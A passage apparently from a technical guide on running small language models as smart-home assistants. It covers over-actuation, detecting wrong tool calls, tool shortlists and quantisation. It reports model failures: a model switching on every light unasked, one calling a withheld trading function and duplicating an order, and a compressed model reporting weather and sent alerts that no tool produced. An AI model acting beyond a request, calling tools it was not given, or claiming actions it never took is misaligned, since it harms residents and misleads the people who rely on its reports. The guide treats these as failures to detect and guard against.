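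The second term is harder to estimate because the study doesn't separate wrong actions from missing ones for most models. Gemma4 E2B failed 17 of the 77 possible requests. The second term would be zero if every failure was an empty list, and 100 × 0.95 × 17/77, or about 21, if every failure was a wrong action. The higher figure is nearly five times the first term, so a developer who measures only over-actuation could miss most of the wrong actions.

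For Qwen3.5 4B, both terms are known. The first is zero, and one wrong action in 77 makes the second about 1.2. By this measure it is one of the safest models in the study, but it would ignore about 69 of every 100 requests, and residents would probably stop using it within a day. The two rates are only useful together, because a developer can bring either one to zero by making the model always act or never act.

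These estimates rest on few cases. Even a model that refuses all 39 impossible requests could have a true over-actuation rate of up to 7.4%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 impossible requests with no errors.

### The live test

Kasnesis and colleagues also ran the whole system in one of the two buildings. They sent it 46 requests in each of three arrangements, and one person judged the results. A request passed if the intended effect happened, nothing else changed, and the reply contained nothing false.

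| | Everything hosted | Only planning and code hosted | Everything local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct commands | 25/26 | 24/26 | 24/26 |
| Schedules, rules and new agents | 15/20 | 15/20 | 12/20 |
| All requests | 40/46 | 39/46 | 36/46 |
| Cost | $2.47 | $0.70 | $0 |

Three requests ran into faults outside the model, such as a framework bug that made one function always return an empty buffer. Excluding those requests, the first two arrangements both scored 39 out of 43, and the local one scored 35.

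When device control moved from Sonnet 5 to a local model, one fewer direct command out of 26 succeeded, a drop of about four points. Kasnesis and colleagues note that the benchmark had predicted a four-point drop. But the agreement depends on one request, and the prediction used Gemma4 26B's score. The live test doesn't show how a model with two or four billion parameters would behave in the same building.

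In the most striking case of over-actuation, a user asked the all-hosted arrangement to turn on the lights when the living-room door opened, and it switched on every light in the house. The two arrangements that handled device control locally replied that there was no door sensor. Sonnet 5 had never acted on an impossible request in the benchmark, so doing well there didn't guarantee good behaviour in the building.

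The study has other limits. The researchers wrote the answer keys themselves and revised a few after seeing the outputs, although the changes slightly favoured the hosted models. The live test's only judge knew which arrangement produced each result. The study covers only two buildings, one framework and one powerful machine. The evidence that small models can fail by acting too much or too little, which is the study's main finding about them, is much stronger than the evidence for any exact rate.

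### Telling a model to hold back

Instructions tend to change how often a model calls tools without making it better at telling when to call them. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that ranged from easy to impossible without a tool. Telling Qwen3-4B that tools were expensive reduced its calls, but it also suppressed calls the model needed. For each call saved per task, accuracy fell by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing.

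Giving the model a numerical threshold doesn't seem to work either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told models with three to eight billion parameters to abstain from answering factual questions if their chance of being right was below a stated level. With the level at 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the level from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one point. The task involved no tools, but telling a model to "act only if you are 90% sure" would probably work no better.

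Results for reasoning before acting are mixed. Ke and colleagues found that turning on Qwen3's thinking mode reduced unnecessary calls but made the models miss more necessary ones. When Sun and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to reason first, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described the call instead of making it. Reasoning can also cause over-actuation. *AdaHome* (2026) reports that Harmony, an earlier home assistant with a compulsory reasoning stage, had a false-positive rate of 37.8% when run on a small model. It over-interpreted plain instructions and activated devices nobody had mentioned.

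### Confidence scores

A developer can also let the model choose freely and have code hold back calls with a low confidence score. This helps only if wrong calls tend to score lower than right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong call scores lower than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A small model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven quantised models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100%, even when most of its answers were wrong. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was close to 0.5 (chance) for models below two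 billion parameters and never exceeded 0.66. Gemma3-12B got 89% of the science questions right, but its confidence barely distinguished those answers from the wrong ones (AUROC 0.509).

Calibration, which rescales the scores so that answers scored 80% are right 80% of the time, can't fix this. Shen proves that a rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order doesn't change the AUROC. Shen then looked for cut-offs that would keep the error rate of the remaining answers below 20%, with 95% confidence. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had such a cut-off, and none had one that would keep the error rate below 10%.

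The probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens are a little more informative. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, used them to rank calls on BFCL. The probability of the tool name the model wrote gave an AUROC of 0.48 on Gemma 3 4B, no better than chance, and 0.56 to 0.67 on three other models. Comparing the probabilities of all candidate names gave 0.76 to 0.88 on three models but only 0.54 on Qwen 3 4B. This comparison took more than twice as long as reading the prompt. These figures are rough because the models made only 13 to 61 errors each.

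Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, averaged the log-probability over every token in the call, including the arguments. On ordinary office, banking and travel tasks, this scored 0.72 to 0.80 for three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models' errors included wrong arguments as well as wrong tools, which may explain the higher scores. Generating four versions of each call and checking whether they agreed took much more computation and scored lower, at 0.65 to 0.70.

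### Reading the model's internal state

The best results come from probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained probes to recognise wrong calls on BFCL, and most reached an AUROC above 0.80. However, a cut-off that caught 90% of the errors from models of about eight billion parameters also flagged 50 to 60% of the correct calls.

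Suppose such a model makes 100 calls, 15 of them wrong, which is typical of the models in that study. The probe would catch 13 or 14 of the errors and also flag 43 to 51 of the 85 correct calls. If the system asked the user about every flagged call, it would interrupt more than half the time. That many interruptions may be acceptable when the calls control locks, but not when they control lamps. The study also left out models with accuracy of about 80% or less, including every model it tried with fewer than seven billion parameters.

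Fine-tuning for tool use may make errors harder to detect. Yeats and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with Hermes-3, a version of the same base model with extra training on tool calls. When set to catch 90% of errors, the probe also flagged 15 to 35% of Llama's correct calls and 50 to 60% of Hermes-3's. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and Llama made many more errors, which gave the probe more examples to learn from.

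Unnecessary tool calls seem easier to detect than calls with wrong arguments. Ke and colleagues predicted unnecessary calls before the model wrote anything, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00. They detected wrong arguments after the model had written the call, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90. They then used these predictions to adjust the model's activations only when a mistake seemed likely. Averaged over six models, unnecessary calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, and correct calls on requests that needed a tool rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. Unlike a stricter prompt, this improved both measures.

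It isn't clear how well this would work in a house. In the tests by Ke and colleagues, the prompts with no right answer offered either no tool or one unsuitable tool, and a probe might learn to recognise those layouts. The case is less obvious when a home has 40 devices and the user asks for one that isn't among them. The method also needs access to activations inside the model, which ordinary serving software may not provide. Yeats and colleagues had to run every reply through a second program because their server exposed only the last layer.

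A signal that can be read from the activations doesn't always give much control over the model's behavior, either. In the Tamil model, a single direction in the activations almost perfectly separated requests that needed a tool from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.998. Subtracting that direction during generation reduced unnecessary calls only from 176 to 126. When hand-written rules for tool use were already in place, the subtraction raised usable replies from 91 to 93 out of 159, and the developers decided not to deploy it.

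Training the model to check itself improves the signal. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5 4B so that its activations would predict whether its answers were correct. On medical exam questions, passing the least certain 8.7% of answers to a person removed 32% of the wrong ones. That is nearly four times as many as random selection would remove, but two thirds of the errors remained. The check also worked much better after the model had answered (AUROC 0.83) than before (0.63), which favours checking a finished tool call just before it runs.

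Any of these scores needs a threshold, and one chosen on one kind of request may fail on another. Moon found that models answered less often as the threshold rose when code applied it to a recalibrated score, whereas putting the threshold in the prompt had not had this effect. But when Moon calibrated the score on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, this method did worse at the 75% level than offering the model the words "I abstain". *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that confidence in the decision to call a tool and confidence in the final answer can be wrong in opposite directions, so each needs its own threshold. A developer would have to set these thresholds using requests from the house itself, and check them again whenever the model, prompt or device list changes.

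## How the length of the tool list changes the choice

The entries for the four tools in the example house take up a few hundred tokens of the prompt. The list grows quickly once a developer connects outside services. Each MCP server adds its own tools, and most agent frameworks put all of them into every prompt, as Caldeira (2026) points out in *Improve SLM tool calling without post-training*.

The number of tools is a poor predictor of prompt size. In Caldeira's test, 443 functions took up about 60,000 tokens, or about 135 each. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a setup where 58 tools took up 55,000 tokens, or about 950 each. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports between 56,000 and 166,000 tokens for 120 cloud-networking tools, depending on how the model splits text into tokens. Zheng and colleagues measured a prompt-processing speed of 1,916 tokens a second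 on a phone. At that speed, a model would take about half a minute to process 60,000 tokens before it wrote anything.

Long lists also contain more similar tools. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) expanded a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500, and some setups then solved fewer problems. The paper attributes the drop to near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions.

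### A test with 443 tools

Caldeira's test used a BFCL category in which each request normally comes with a handful of candidate functions. Caldeira pooled all the functions into one list of 443 and ran 200 requests against it, first with the whole list in the prompt and then with about ten tools that a search had picked for each request. The models ran locally and had one turn to write a call, which the program never executed. These are the name accuracies, with the gain from the shortlist in percentage points:

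| Model | All 443 tools | Ten retrieved tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.5% | 84.5% | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 92.0% | 86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.0% | 87.0% | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0% | 91.0% | 12 |

Cutting the full list to ten tools shrank the tool descriptions from about 60,000 tokens to 1,400. With the ten-tool list, the 8B model beat the 70B model that had the full list. When both had ten tools, their results differed by two requests out of 200.

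The low scores have different causes. The two small Llamas usually failed to write a valid call, so they rarely chose a wrong tool. With the shortlist, their parsing failures fell to zero. Qwen2.5 7B could still write calls, but in most of its errors it named the wrong function. Caldeira attributes the difference to model size, but Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are almost the same size, so training or the chat template probably matters too. Constrained decoding would have made the Llamas write valid calls, but they would still have had to choose from 443 names.

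Software settings can also cause this kind of failure. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) found that small Qwen2.5 models often return nothing when the system prompt is long, typically because the output hits a token limit or the template uses up the available space. If accuracy collapses on a long list, a developer should check the raw replies before concluding that the model chose the wrong tools.

Pooling the functions may have made the full list look worse than it is. When Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) pooled another BFCL category for *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, their list included both `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`. A scorer that accepts only one of those names will reject some sensible calls. Caldeira's test also had a correct function for every request, so it can't show whether a shorter list reduces or increases over-actuation.

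The shortlist mainly improves the choice of tool, and Caldeira warns that it does little for the arguments. In an older experiment, Paramanayakam, Karatzas and colleagues gave compressed models shortlists drawn from 51 BFCL functions (*Less is More: Optimizing Function Calling for LLM Execution on Edge Devices*, 2024). Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool 93.8% of the time, but it both chose the right tool and used it properly only 44.2% of the time.

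### Larger models lose less

Large hosted models cope much better with long lists. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three inexpensive hosted models each lost about ten points when the list grew from 10 to 100 tools. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 98.4% to 88.2%. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) found an average loss of only 2.3 points from padding the prompt to 128 tools, in a test that included several GPT models. That test had 31 items per condition and took its extra tools from unrelated domains, which makes them easy to rule out. A list of similar tools, such as six kinds of lamp control, would be a harder test.

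A shortlist can lower a strong model's accuracy, because the search sometimes discards the right tool and a model that can read the whole list gains little from it. *TRACER* (2026) shortlists tools based on the steps the agent has already taken. Three of four large models did better when shown five of 128 tools than when shown all of them, and GPT-5.4 improved by 4.7 points. On a banking benchmark, however, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did better with the full list.

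### How code builds a shortlist

Code indexes the name and description of every tool once, before any request arrives. When a request comes in, the code scores each tool by how well it matches the request and keeps the best k. The prompt then lists only those k tools, and the model picks from them as usual.

The score can come from keywords or from embeddings. BM25, the standard keyword method, scores a description by the words it shares with the request, giving rare words more weight. In the example house, "dim the living room lamp" shares the word "lamp" with the description of `set_light`, so that tool ranks high. "It's too dark in here" shares no useful word with that description. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so it could still match "dark" to "brightness".

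Caldeira found that BM25 and embeddings scored within a few points of each other, but warns against relying on that result. BFCL requests often repeat the wording of the function they need. For example, a request for the price of tomatoes at Whole Foods goes with `whole_foods.check_price`. Company tools tend to have names like `case_update_v3`, and employees don't use those words in their requests.

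Repantis and colleagues measured how much the wording matters. BM25 ranked the correct tool first for 60% of BFCL requests but only 33% of requests in MetaTool, a benchmark where a question about time dilation may need a tool called `reflect_notes`. A small embedding model ranked the correct tool first for 60% of MetaTool requests. Even on BFCL, embeddings put the correct tool in the top five for 97.5% of test requests, compared with 84.2% for BM25. Embeddings don't solve the problem for very large tool lists, though. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (2025) tested search models on 43,000 tools and found that even those that did well on ordinary documents did poorly.

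Paramanayakam and colleagues narrow the gap in wording by running the language model twice. In the first run, the model is given no tools and describes the ones it would need. Code then searches for real tools that resemble those descriptions. Another remedy is to merge redundant tools in the registry and retrieve from those that remain. Liu, Garcia and colleagues did this in *ToolScope* and improved tool selection by 8.38% to 38.6%.

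### Retrieval sets a ceiling

Let s be the share of requests for which the correct tool is on the shortlist, and c the share of those for which the model then picks it. If the program rejects any name that isn't on the shortlist, the model can't succeed on the remaining requests, so:

name accuracy = s × c + (1 − s) × 0 = s × c

Since c can't be more than 1, name accuracy can't be more than s, however good the model is. Full-call accuracy is lower still, because the arguments also have to be right.

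Repantis and colleagues measured both factors on 120 BFCL requests, using BM25 to build the shortlist and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to choose exactly one tool from it:

| Tools shown | Correct tool shown (s) | Chosen when shown (c) | Name accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

With one tool and a forced choice, c has to be 100%. In the middle row, a small trained program used the search scores to decide how many tools to show for each request. Longer lists raised s and lowered c. For the 23 requests where the search ranked the correct tool second to fifth, Claude picked it from the list of five only 60.9% of the time.

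The formula also helps interpret Caldeira's results. If every model received the same shortlists, s was at least 92%, because Llama 3.1 8B scored 92%. Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 84.5%, must then have picked the correct tool in 84.5% to 91.8% of the cases where it was available.

Suppose the number of tools in the example house grows to 60. The search puts the correct tool in the top three for 80% of requests and in the top ten for 95%. The model picks correctly from three tools 95% of the time and from ten tools 85% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern above.

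- At k = 3, name accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%.
- At k = 10, it is 0.95 × 0.85 = about 81%.

Here the longer list is better unless c at ten tools falls below 80%, since 0.95 × 0.80 equals the shorter list's 76%. A weaker model that picks correctly from ten tools only 75% of the time would score 71%, and should get the shorter list. The best k depends on both the search and the model. A developer can find it by logging whether the correct tool was on the shortlist each time a test request fails.

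Published tests suggest that 5 to 20 tools is a reasonable starting range. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), Qwen3-4B's F1 score, which penalises both missing and unnecessary tools, was 0.387, 0.393 and 0.382 with 5, 10 and 20 tools per search, but fell to 0.189 with 40. Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* that a trained 8B model's accuracy rose up to 20 candidates and stopped improving at 30.

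Retrieval limits accuracy more when one request needs several tools, because the search must find all of them. If it finds each tool 95% of the time, independently, it finds both tools for "dim the lamp and lock the door" only about 90% of the time. In one part of *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025), retrieval found barely more than half of the needed tools for most models, and every performance measure was much lower than without retrieval.

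### Categories, filters and stepwise discovery

A developer can also sort the tools into fixed categories, such as lighting, heating and locks. The model or a simple classifier picks a category, and the prompt shows only the tools in it. This needs no search index, and a server can keep each category's prompt in memory instead of reprocessing it for every request. But the same limit on accuracy applies, because the model can't choose the correct tool if the category is wrong. Qwen3.5 2B misclassified more than a third of requests even with the four intents in Wactorz. Errors also compound when categories are nested. With three levels, each 90% accurate, the prompt would include the correct tool 73% of the time.

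Deep category trees can work badly even for very large models. Zhou and colleagues had Llama-4-Maverick, which has 402 billion parameters, choose from a catalogue of 1,419 functions by going from category to service to function. It found exactly the right set of functions for 8.6% of requests, compared with 30.6% when it could search the catalogue by keyword repeatedly. Each request needed several tools, and one missing or extra tool counted as a failure, so a home system with three well-chosen categories should do much better.

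Categories can also separate tools that people use together. Paramanayakam and colleagues give the example of translating a document and then opening it in a browser, which needs tools from two categories. They grouped tools by the requests that use them instead of by their descriptions.

Code can filter tools by state or permission without interpreting the request, so it doesn't lose a usable tool by misreading a sentence. If the heating is offline, it can leave out `set_thermostat`, and if the request comes from a guest's phone, it can leave out `set_lock`. These filters are as accurate as the records they use. They may not shorten the list much, since most of a house's tools are usually available to the people who live there. A developer can apply them first and then search the remaining tools.

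In stepwise discovery, the model starts with few tools or none and searches for more when it needs them. ToolRegistry's *tool discovery* documentation describes a search tool that accepts an exact name or a keyword query and returns the full schema of each match. In the house, the model would search for "dim a lamp", read the entry for `set_light` and then call it. This takes at least two model runs instead of one, and it works only if the model calls the search tool when it should.

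Zhou and colleagues select tools in three stages. The model divides the request into steps, a search retrieves up to 15 candidate tools for each step, and the model picks one. Splitting the request first keeps the words of one step from interfering with the search for another. Before training on this procedure, Qwen3-8B chose exactly the right set of tools for 20.5% of requests. After training, it reached 41.5%, and a 1.7B model reached 37.6%. Training can also remove the need for tool descriptions in the prompt, at least for a registry that rarely changes.

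### When the right tool is missing

If the shortlist omits the correct tool, the model can't fulfill the request and should decline. But the shortlist contains the tools that most resemble the request, which makes a substitution error more likely. The same problem arises when no registered tool can do what the user asked. For example, the description of `set_light` includes "0 turns it off", so if there is no TV tool, a keyword search for "turn off the TV" may well rank the lamp control first.

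In Lee's refusal test, none of the ten tools listed for each request was the right one. Qwen3-4B declined only about half of the English requests. It would probably decline less often in a real system, because the test prompts included two worked examples with the answer "None".

This changes the comparison between k = 3 and k = 10. Suppose that the model declines 60% of the time when the correct tool is missing, and that every mistake it makes when the tool is present is a wrong call. Out of 100 requests, the shorter list produces 76 correct calls and 12 wrong ones, while the longer list produces about 81 correct and 16 wrong. The k with the highest accuracy can also cause the most unwanted actions, so a developer might prefer the shorter list for a house with many locks.

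Code can provide a fallback for when the shortlist has no suitable tool. *Dynamic Tool Selection* (Rao, 2026) adds a tool that searches the rest of the registry. Zhou and colleagues drop every candidate below a minimum score, and if none remain, their program skips that step without asking the model to choose. Paramanayakam and colleagues instead show the model the full list when the best matches score below 0.5 on average. That is reasonable with their 46 or 51 tools, but with 443 it would give a small Llama the same prompt that made it stop writing valid calls. Showing the full list also gives the model more wrong tools to choose from when no tool can fulfil the request.

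### A shortlist is not a permission check

A model can still call a tool that has been left out of its prompt. In *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which the BFCL benchmark temporarily withholds a function that the user's request needs. They audited 78 cases where xLAM-2-8b, a model trained for tool use, failed to refuse, and found that it called the withheld function in 92.3% of them.

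In one case, the user wanted to buy shares while `place_order` was missing from the tool list. The model called `place_order` anyway, with correct arguments. When the benchmark restored the function on the next turn, the model called it again and created a duplicate order. The first call had evidently taken effect even though the function was hidden.

The same thing can happen in a house if the program looks up proposed calls in the full registry. If a guest asks to unlock the front door and the prompt omits `set_lock`, the model can still write the call from its training or an earlier turn, and the door will open. Checking the name against the shortlist would stop that call, but tools are shortlisted only by how well they match the request, so anyone who says "unlock the front door" can get `set_lock` shortlisted, including someone on the porch. Falling back to the full list would also restore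 tools that a permission filter had removed, unless code applies the filter again. The gate code should therefore check who may open the door.

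## What quantisation does to tool use

Developers usually publish a language model with 16 bits for each weight, and the four-bit files that most people run at home are compressed copies. Quantisation shifts nearly every weight slightly, so the compressed model may choose tools differently from the original.

### Rounding a block of weights

llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models locally, divides the weights into small blocks. Each block has a scale, which is the size of one rounding step, and the program stores each weight as a whole number of steps:

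stored number = round(weight ÷ scale)

restored weight = stored number × scale

The largest weight in the block sets the scale. In a simple symmetric version, the stored numbers run from −127 to 127 at 8 bits, −7 to 7 at 4 bits, and −1 to 1 at 2 bits.

In a simplified example, a block has only four weights: 0.70, −0.32, 0.14 and −0.04. At 4 bits the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.1. The second weight is −3.2 steps, which rounds to −3, so the model uses −0.30 instead of −0.32. At 2 bits the scale is 0.70, and the other three weights round to zero because their magnitudes are all less than half of that.

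| Original weight | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| −0.32 | −0.320 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.14 | 0.138 | 0.10 | 0 |
| −0.04 | −0.039 | 0 | 0 |
| Average error | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.125 |

The 4-bit block roughly resembles the original, but three of the four weights in the 2-bit block have rounded to zero. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the standard approximation for the variance of the error, which is the square of the step divided by 12. Removing one bit about doubles the step, so the variance about quadruples. The approximation assumes fairly fine steps and becomes unreliable when most of a block rounds to zero.

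Small blocks limit the damage from unusually large weights. Without the 0.70, the largest weight in the example would be 0.32, and the 4-bit step would shrink from 0.1 to about 0.046.

### What Q4_K_M means

Model files carry labels such as Q4_0, Q4_K_M and Q3_K_S, where the number after the Q is the nominal number of bits per weight. Q4_0 is an older format that stores one scale for each block of 32 weights. If the scale takes 16 bits, a block needs 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight.

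The K marks a newer family of formats, which collect 256 weights into a super-block, split it into smaller groups, and compress the groups' scales as well. The last letter stands for small, medium or large and identifies a mix of precisions, because these files keep some layers at higher precision than the label suggests. In *Quantization imrovements for k_quants*, a change to llama.cpp's code, Q4_K_S files store parts of the first two layers at 6 bits. *CarbonCall* (Paramanayakam, Karatzas and colleagues, 2025) describes Q4_K_M as having "K-bit activations and M-bit weights", but neither letter stands for a number of bits.

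A model with four billion parameters takes up 4 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 8 GB at 16 bits per weight, and 2.25 GB at 4.5 bits. Real files are often a little larger. Kurt's Q4_K_M version of Llama 3.1 8B was 69.41% smaller than the 16-bit file, or about 4.9 bits per weight. At that rate, a four-billion-parameter model would take up 2.45 GB. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 24-billion-parameter model needed 10.9 GB just to hold a context of 131,072 tokens.

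Compression also saves time, though less for tool calls than for conversation. On a server processor, Kurt's Q4_K_M file generated 5.1 tokens a second, compared with 2.8 for the 16-bit file, but it processed prompts only about 10% faster. At those speeds, a 1,000-token prompt followed by a 40-token call would take about 19 seconds instead of 27.

On five general benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 69.5 at 16 bits and 69.2 at Q4_K_M. At 3 bits, the loss depended on the quantisation recipe. On school arithmetic, the small 3-bit version lost 9.3 points and the large 3-bit version lost 3.6. None of these benchmarks involved tools, and a model can get noticeably worse at writing tool calls while losing very little general knowledge.

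### Three Polish models from 8 bits to 2

*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) tested tool use directly. Its benchmark, PolAgentBench, has 67 tasks in a simulated weather service with five tools, which look up current weather, fetch a forecast, send an alert, convert a temperature and list nearby cities. The requests are mostly in Polish and the tool descriptions are in English. Fifteen tasks are short probes for specific mistakes. The other 52 are harder, and most are chains of two to six calls in which each call after the first needs the result of an earlier one.

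In one task, the model has to check the weather in Katowice, list the cities within 80 kilometres, fetch a four-day forecast for the first city on the list, and give the average temperature of days two and four in Fahrenheit. The first city is Kraków, the farthest away, so a model that uses the nearest city instead gets the task wrong.

Prejzner ran three models at six precisions each. Bielik 11B is a Polish model with 11 billion parameters. Bielik-Minitron 7B is a smaller model that its developers made by removing parts of an 11B Bielik model and training what was left to imitate it. Llama-PLLuM 8B comes from a different Polish project and builds on Meta's Llama 3.1. These are the shares of tasks each one passed:

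| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.806 | 0.836 | 0.746 | 0.537 | 0.716 | 0.045 |
| Bielik-Minitron 7B | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.522 | 0.507 | 0.463 | 0.149 |
| Llama-PLLuM 8B | 0.194 | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.015 |

All three models pass far fewer tasks at 2 bits than at 3. Bielik 11B drops from 48 tasks to 3, the 7B model from 31 to 10, and PLLuM from 15 to 1. In total, 81 results changed from a pass to a failure and only one changed the other way. The drop is significant for each model (p < 0.001).

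No model's scores fall steadily as precision drops towards the cliff. The 7B model's scores from 8 to 3 bits are statistically indistinguishable, and PLLuM is so weak at these tasks that precision hardly matters until 2 bits. Prejzner attributes the cliff's position to quantisation and nearly everything else to the individual model.

Three models are weak evidence for a general threshold, particularly when one derives from another's family and the third passed few tasks to begin with. PLLuM had also scored below 0.5 on the easy tasks at 8 bits, failing a check that Prejzner set in advance. But Hu (2026), in the English-language study *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, found a collapse at the same point when running Llama 3.1 8B on order-processing tasks. The model completed 16 tasks under normal conditions at 3 bits but fewer than eight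 at 2 bits, so Hu excluded the 2-bit version.

The 2-bit Llama still wrote strictly well-formed calls in 102 of 120 runs, but it usually repeated one call until it ran out of steps. A developer who checked only whether the output parsed could have missed the problem.

### How each model failed

At 2 bits, Bielik 11B mostly stopped using tools. In 37 of its 64 failures, it gave a correctly formatted final answer at the first step without calling a tool. All but one of those answers reported a temperature, a forecast or a sent alert that no tool had produced. Fifteen of the invented answers repeated the temperature from an example sentence in the prompt, which said that it was 7.5°C and raining in Kraków.

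In the example house, this would mean the model tells a resident the front door is locked without calling `set_lock`. A gate can't stop that, because there is no call to check. To catch this, the program would have to compare the reply with its own record of executed calls.

The 7B model failed more slowly than the 11B model. At 2 bits, its typical failure took four steps and about 9,100 tokens, compared with one step and 1,500 tokens for the 11B model. At 3 bits, 27 of the 7B model's 36 failures used every step the task allowed. Its typical failure at that level used nearly eight times as many tokens as a success, so a user would wait much longer for a failure than for a success.

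Its most distinctive error appeared at 8 bits, before any heavy compression. PolAgentBench requires each call to have an `action` field that says `call_tool`, followed by the tool's name in a separate field. The 7B model wrote its first two calls correctly. When a third tool entered the chain, it put the tool's name in the `action` field:

```json
{"action": "convert_temperature",
 "arguments": {"value": 2.5, "from_unit": "celsius"}}
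```

The parser rejected this as an unknown action, and the conversion never ran. The 8-bit model failed all six English tasks with three tools this way, although a repair layer that rewrote the call fixed five of them. The tasks don't show whether the failures came from having a third tool or from something about `convert_temperature`, which is usually the third tool in those chains.

PLLuM failed in much the same way at every precision. Between 72% and 92% of its steps parsed, but it called tools in the wrong order or gave wrong values. Even if every failure that involved a formatting error were excused, it would score about 51% at best.

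These differences limit what a developer can carry over from one model to another. A repair layer would help the 7B model considerably at 8 bits, when it fails by putting a name in the wrong place, but it would not help an 11B model that makes up weather data.

### The dip at 4 bits and a misplaced cliff

The 11B model passed 53.7% of tasks at 4 bits, well below its scores at both 5 and 3 bits. Taken alone, each difference looks significant (p = 0.0043 and p = 0.029). This is the most worrying result for home users because 4 bits is the usual choice for local models.

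The dip is no longer statistically significant after two corrections. Ten pairs of tasks give the model the same prompt and differ only in how the benchmark scores the answer, so counting both tasks in a pair overstates the evidence. Prejzner also made 14 comparisons for this model, enough that some low p-values will appear by chance. After removing the pairs and adjusting for the number of comparisons, the p-values are 0.27 and 0.86. Prejzner therefore reports the dip without claiming it is real, and has no explanation for it.

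The comparison with 8 bits is stronger evidence of a loss at 4 bits. Nineteen tasks passed only at 8 bits and one passed only at 4 bits, though this count still includes the paired tasks. Even if the loss is real, it may be specific to one file, since the 7B model did slightly better at 4 bits than at 8.

An early scoring fault led the benchmark to put the threshold in the wrong place. Some correct answers were awkward decimals such as 7.76, so a model that rounded an intermediate result to one decimal place got a slightly different final answer and was marked wrong. This affected 14 of 96 arithmetic failures in the first full run, where the collapse seemed to happen between 4 and 3 bits (p = 0.0215). Prejzner rebuilt the tasks so that rounding couldn't change the answer. The difference between 4 and 3 bits was then no longer significant, and the collapse appeared one step lower.

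Another scoring rule, which Prejzner left in place, rejected the number 46.4 because the answer had to be a text string. In a separate arithmetic test, accepting a number in place of a string raises the 8-bit 11B model's score from two out of ten to nine out of ten on problems that need four calls. On problems that need one call, the 3-bit version got all ten right and the 8-bit version got one.

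Random sampling had a larger effect than most changes in precision. The main results use greedy decoding, but when Prejzner ran the 8-bit 11B model with sampling at a temperature of 0.7, three random seeds gave 8, 49 and 48 passes out of 67. At 3 bits they gave 13, 43 and 51. Malformed calls were common in the two lowest-scoring runs.

### Sixteen bits against four

Prejzner's tests start at 8 bits, so they can't show what a model loses going from 16 bits to 4. García-Carrasco and colleagues made that comparison with three Qwen3.5 models. Each model, running as an agent, attempted 15 data-engineering tasks five times each. The tasks included cleaning a public-transport timetable and linking museums to the nearest stop. The agents had tools for reading, writing and editing files, running commands and submitting the result.

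| Model | Passed at 4 bits | Passed at 16 bits | Gain from 16 bits, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 10.7% | 9.3% | −1.3 (−10.7 to 8.0) |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.3% | 69.3% | −8.0 (−17.3 to 1.3) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 80.0% | 81.3% | 1.3 (−8.0 to 10.7) |

None of the differences is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the intervals are wide, and the 9B model could be losing as much as 10.7 points to compression.

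The number of parameters matters far more than quantisation in this test. The weights of a two-billion-parameter model take up about 4 GB at 16 bits. A four-billion-parameter model at Q4_K_M needs about 2.5 GB, and it passed more than eight times as many attempts. For a household with limited memory, the larger model at 4 bits is the better choice.

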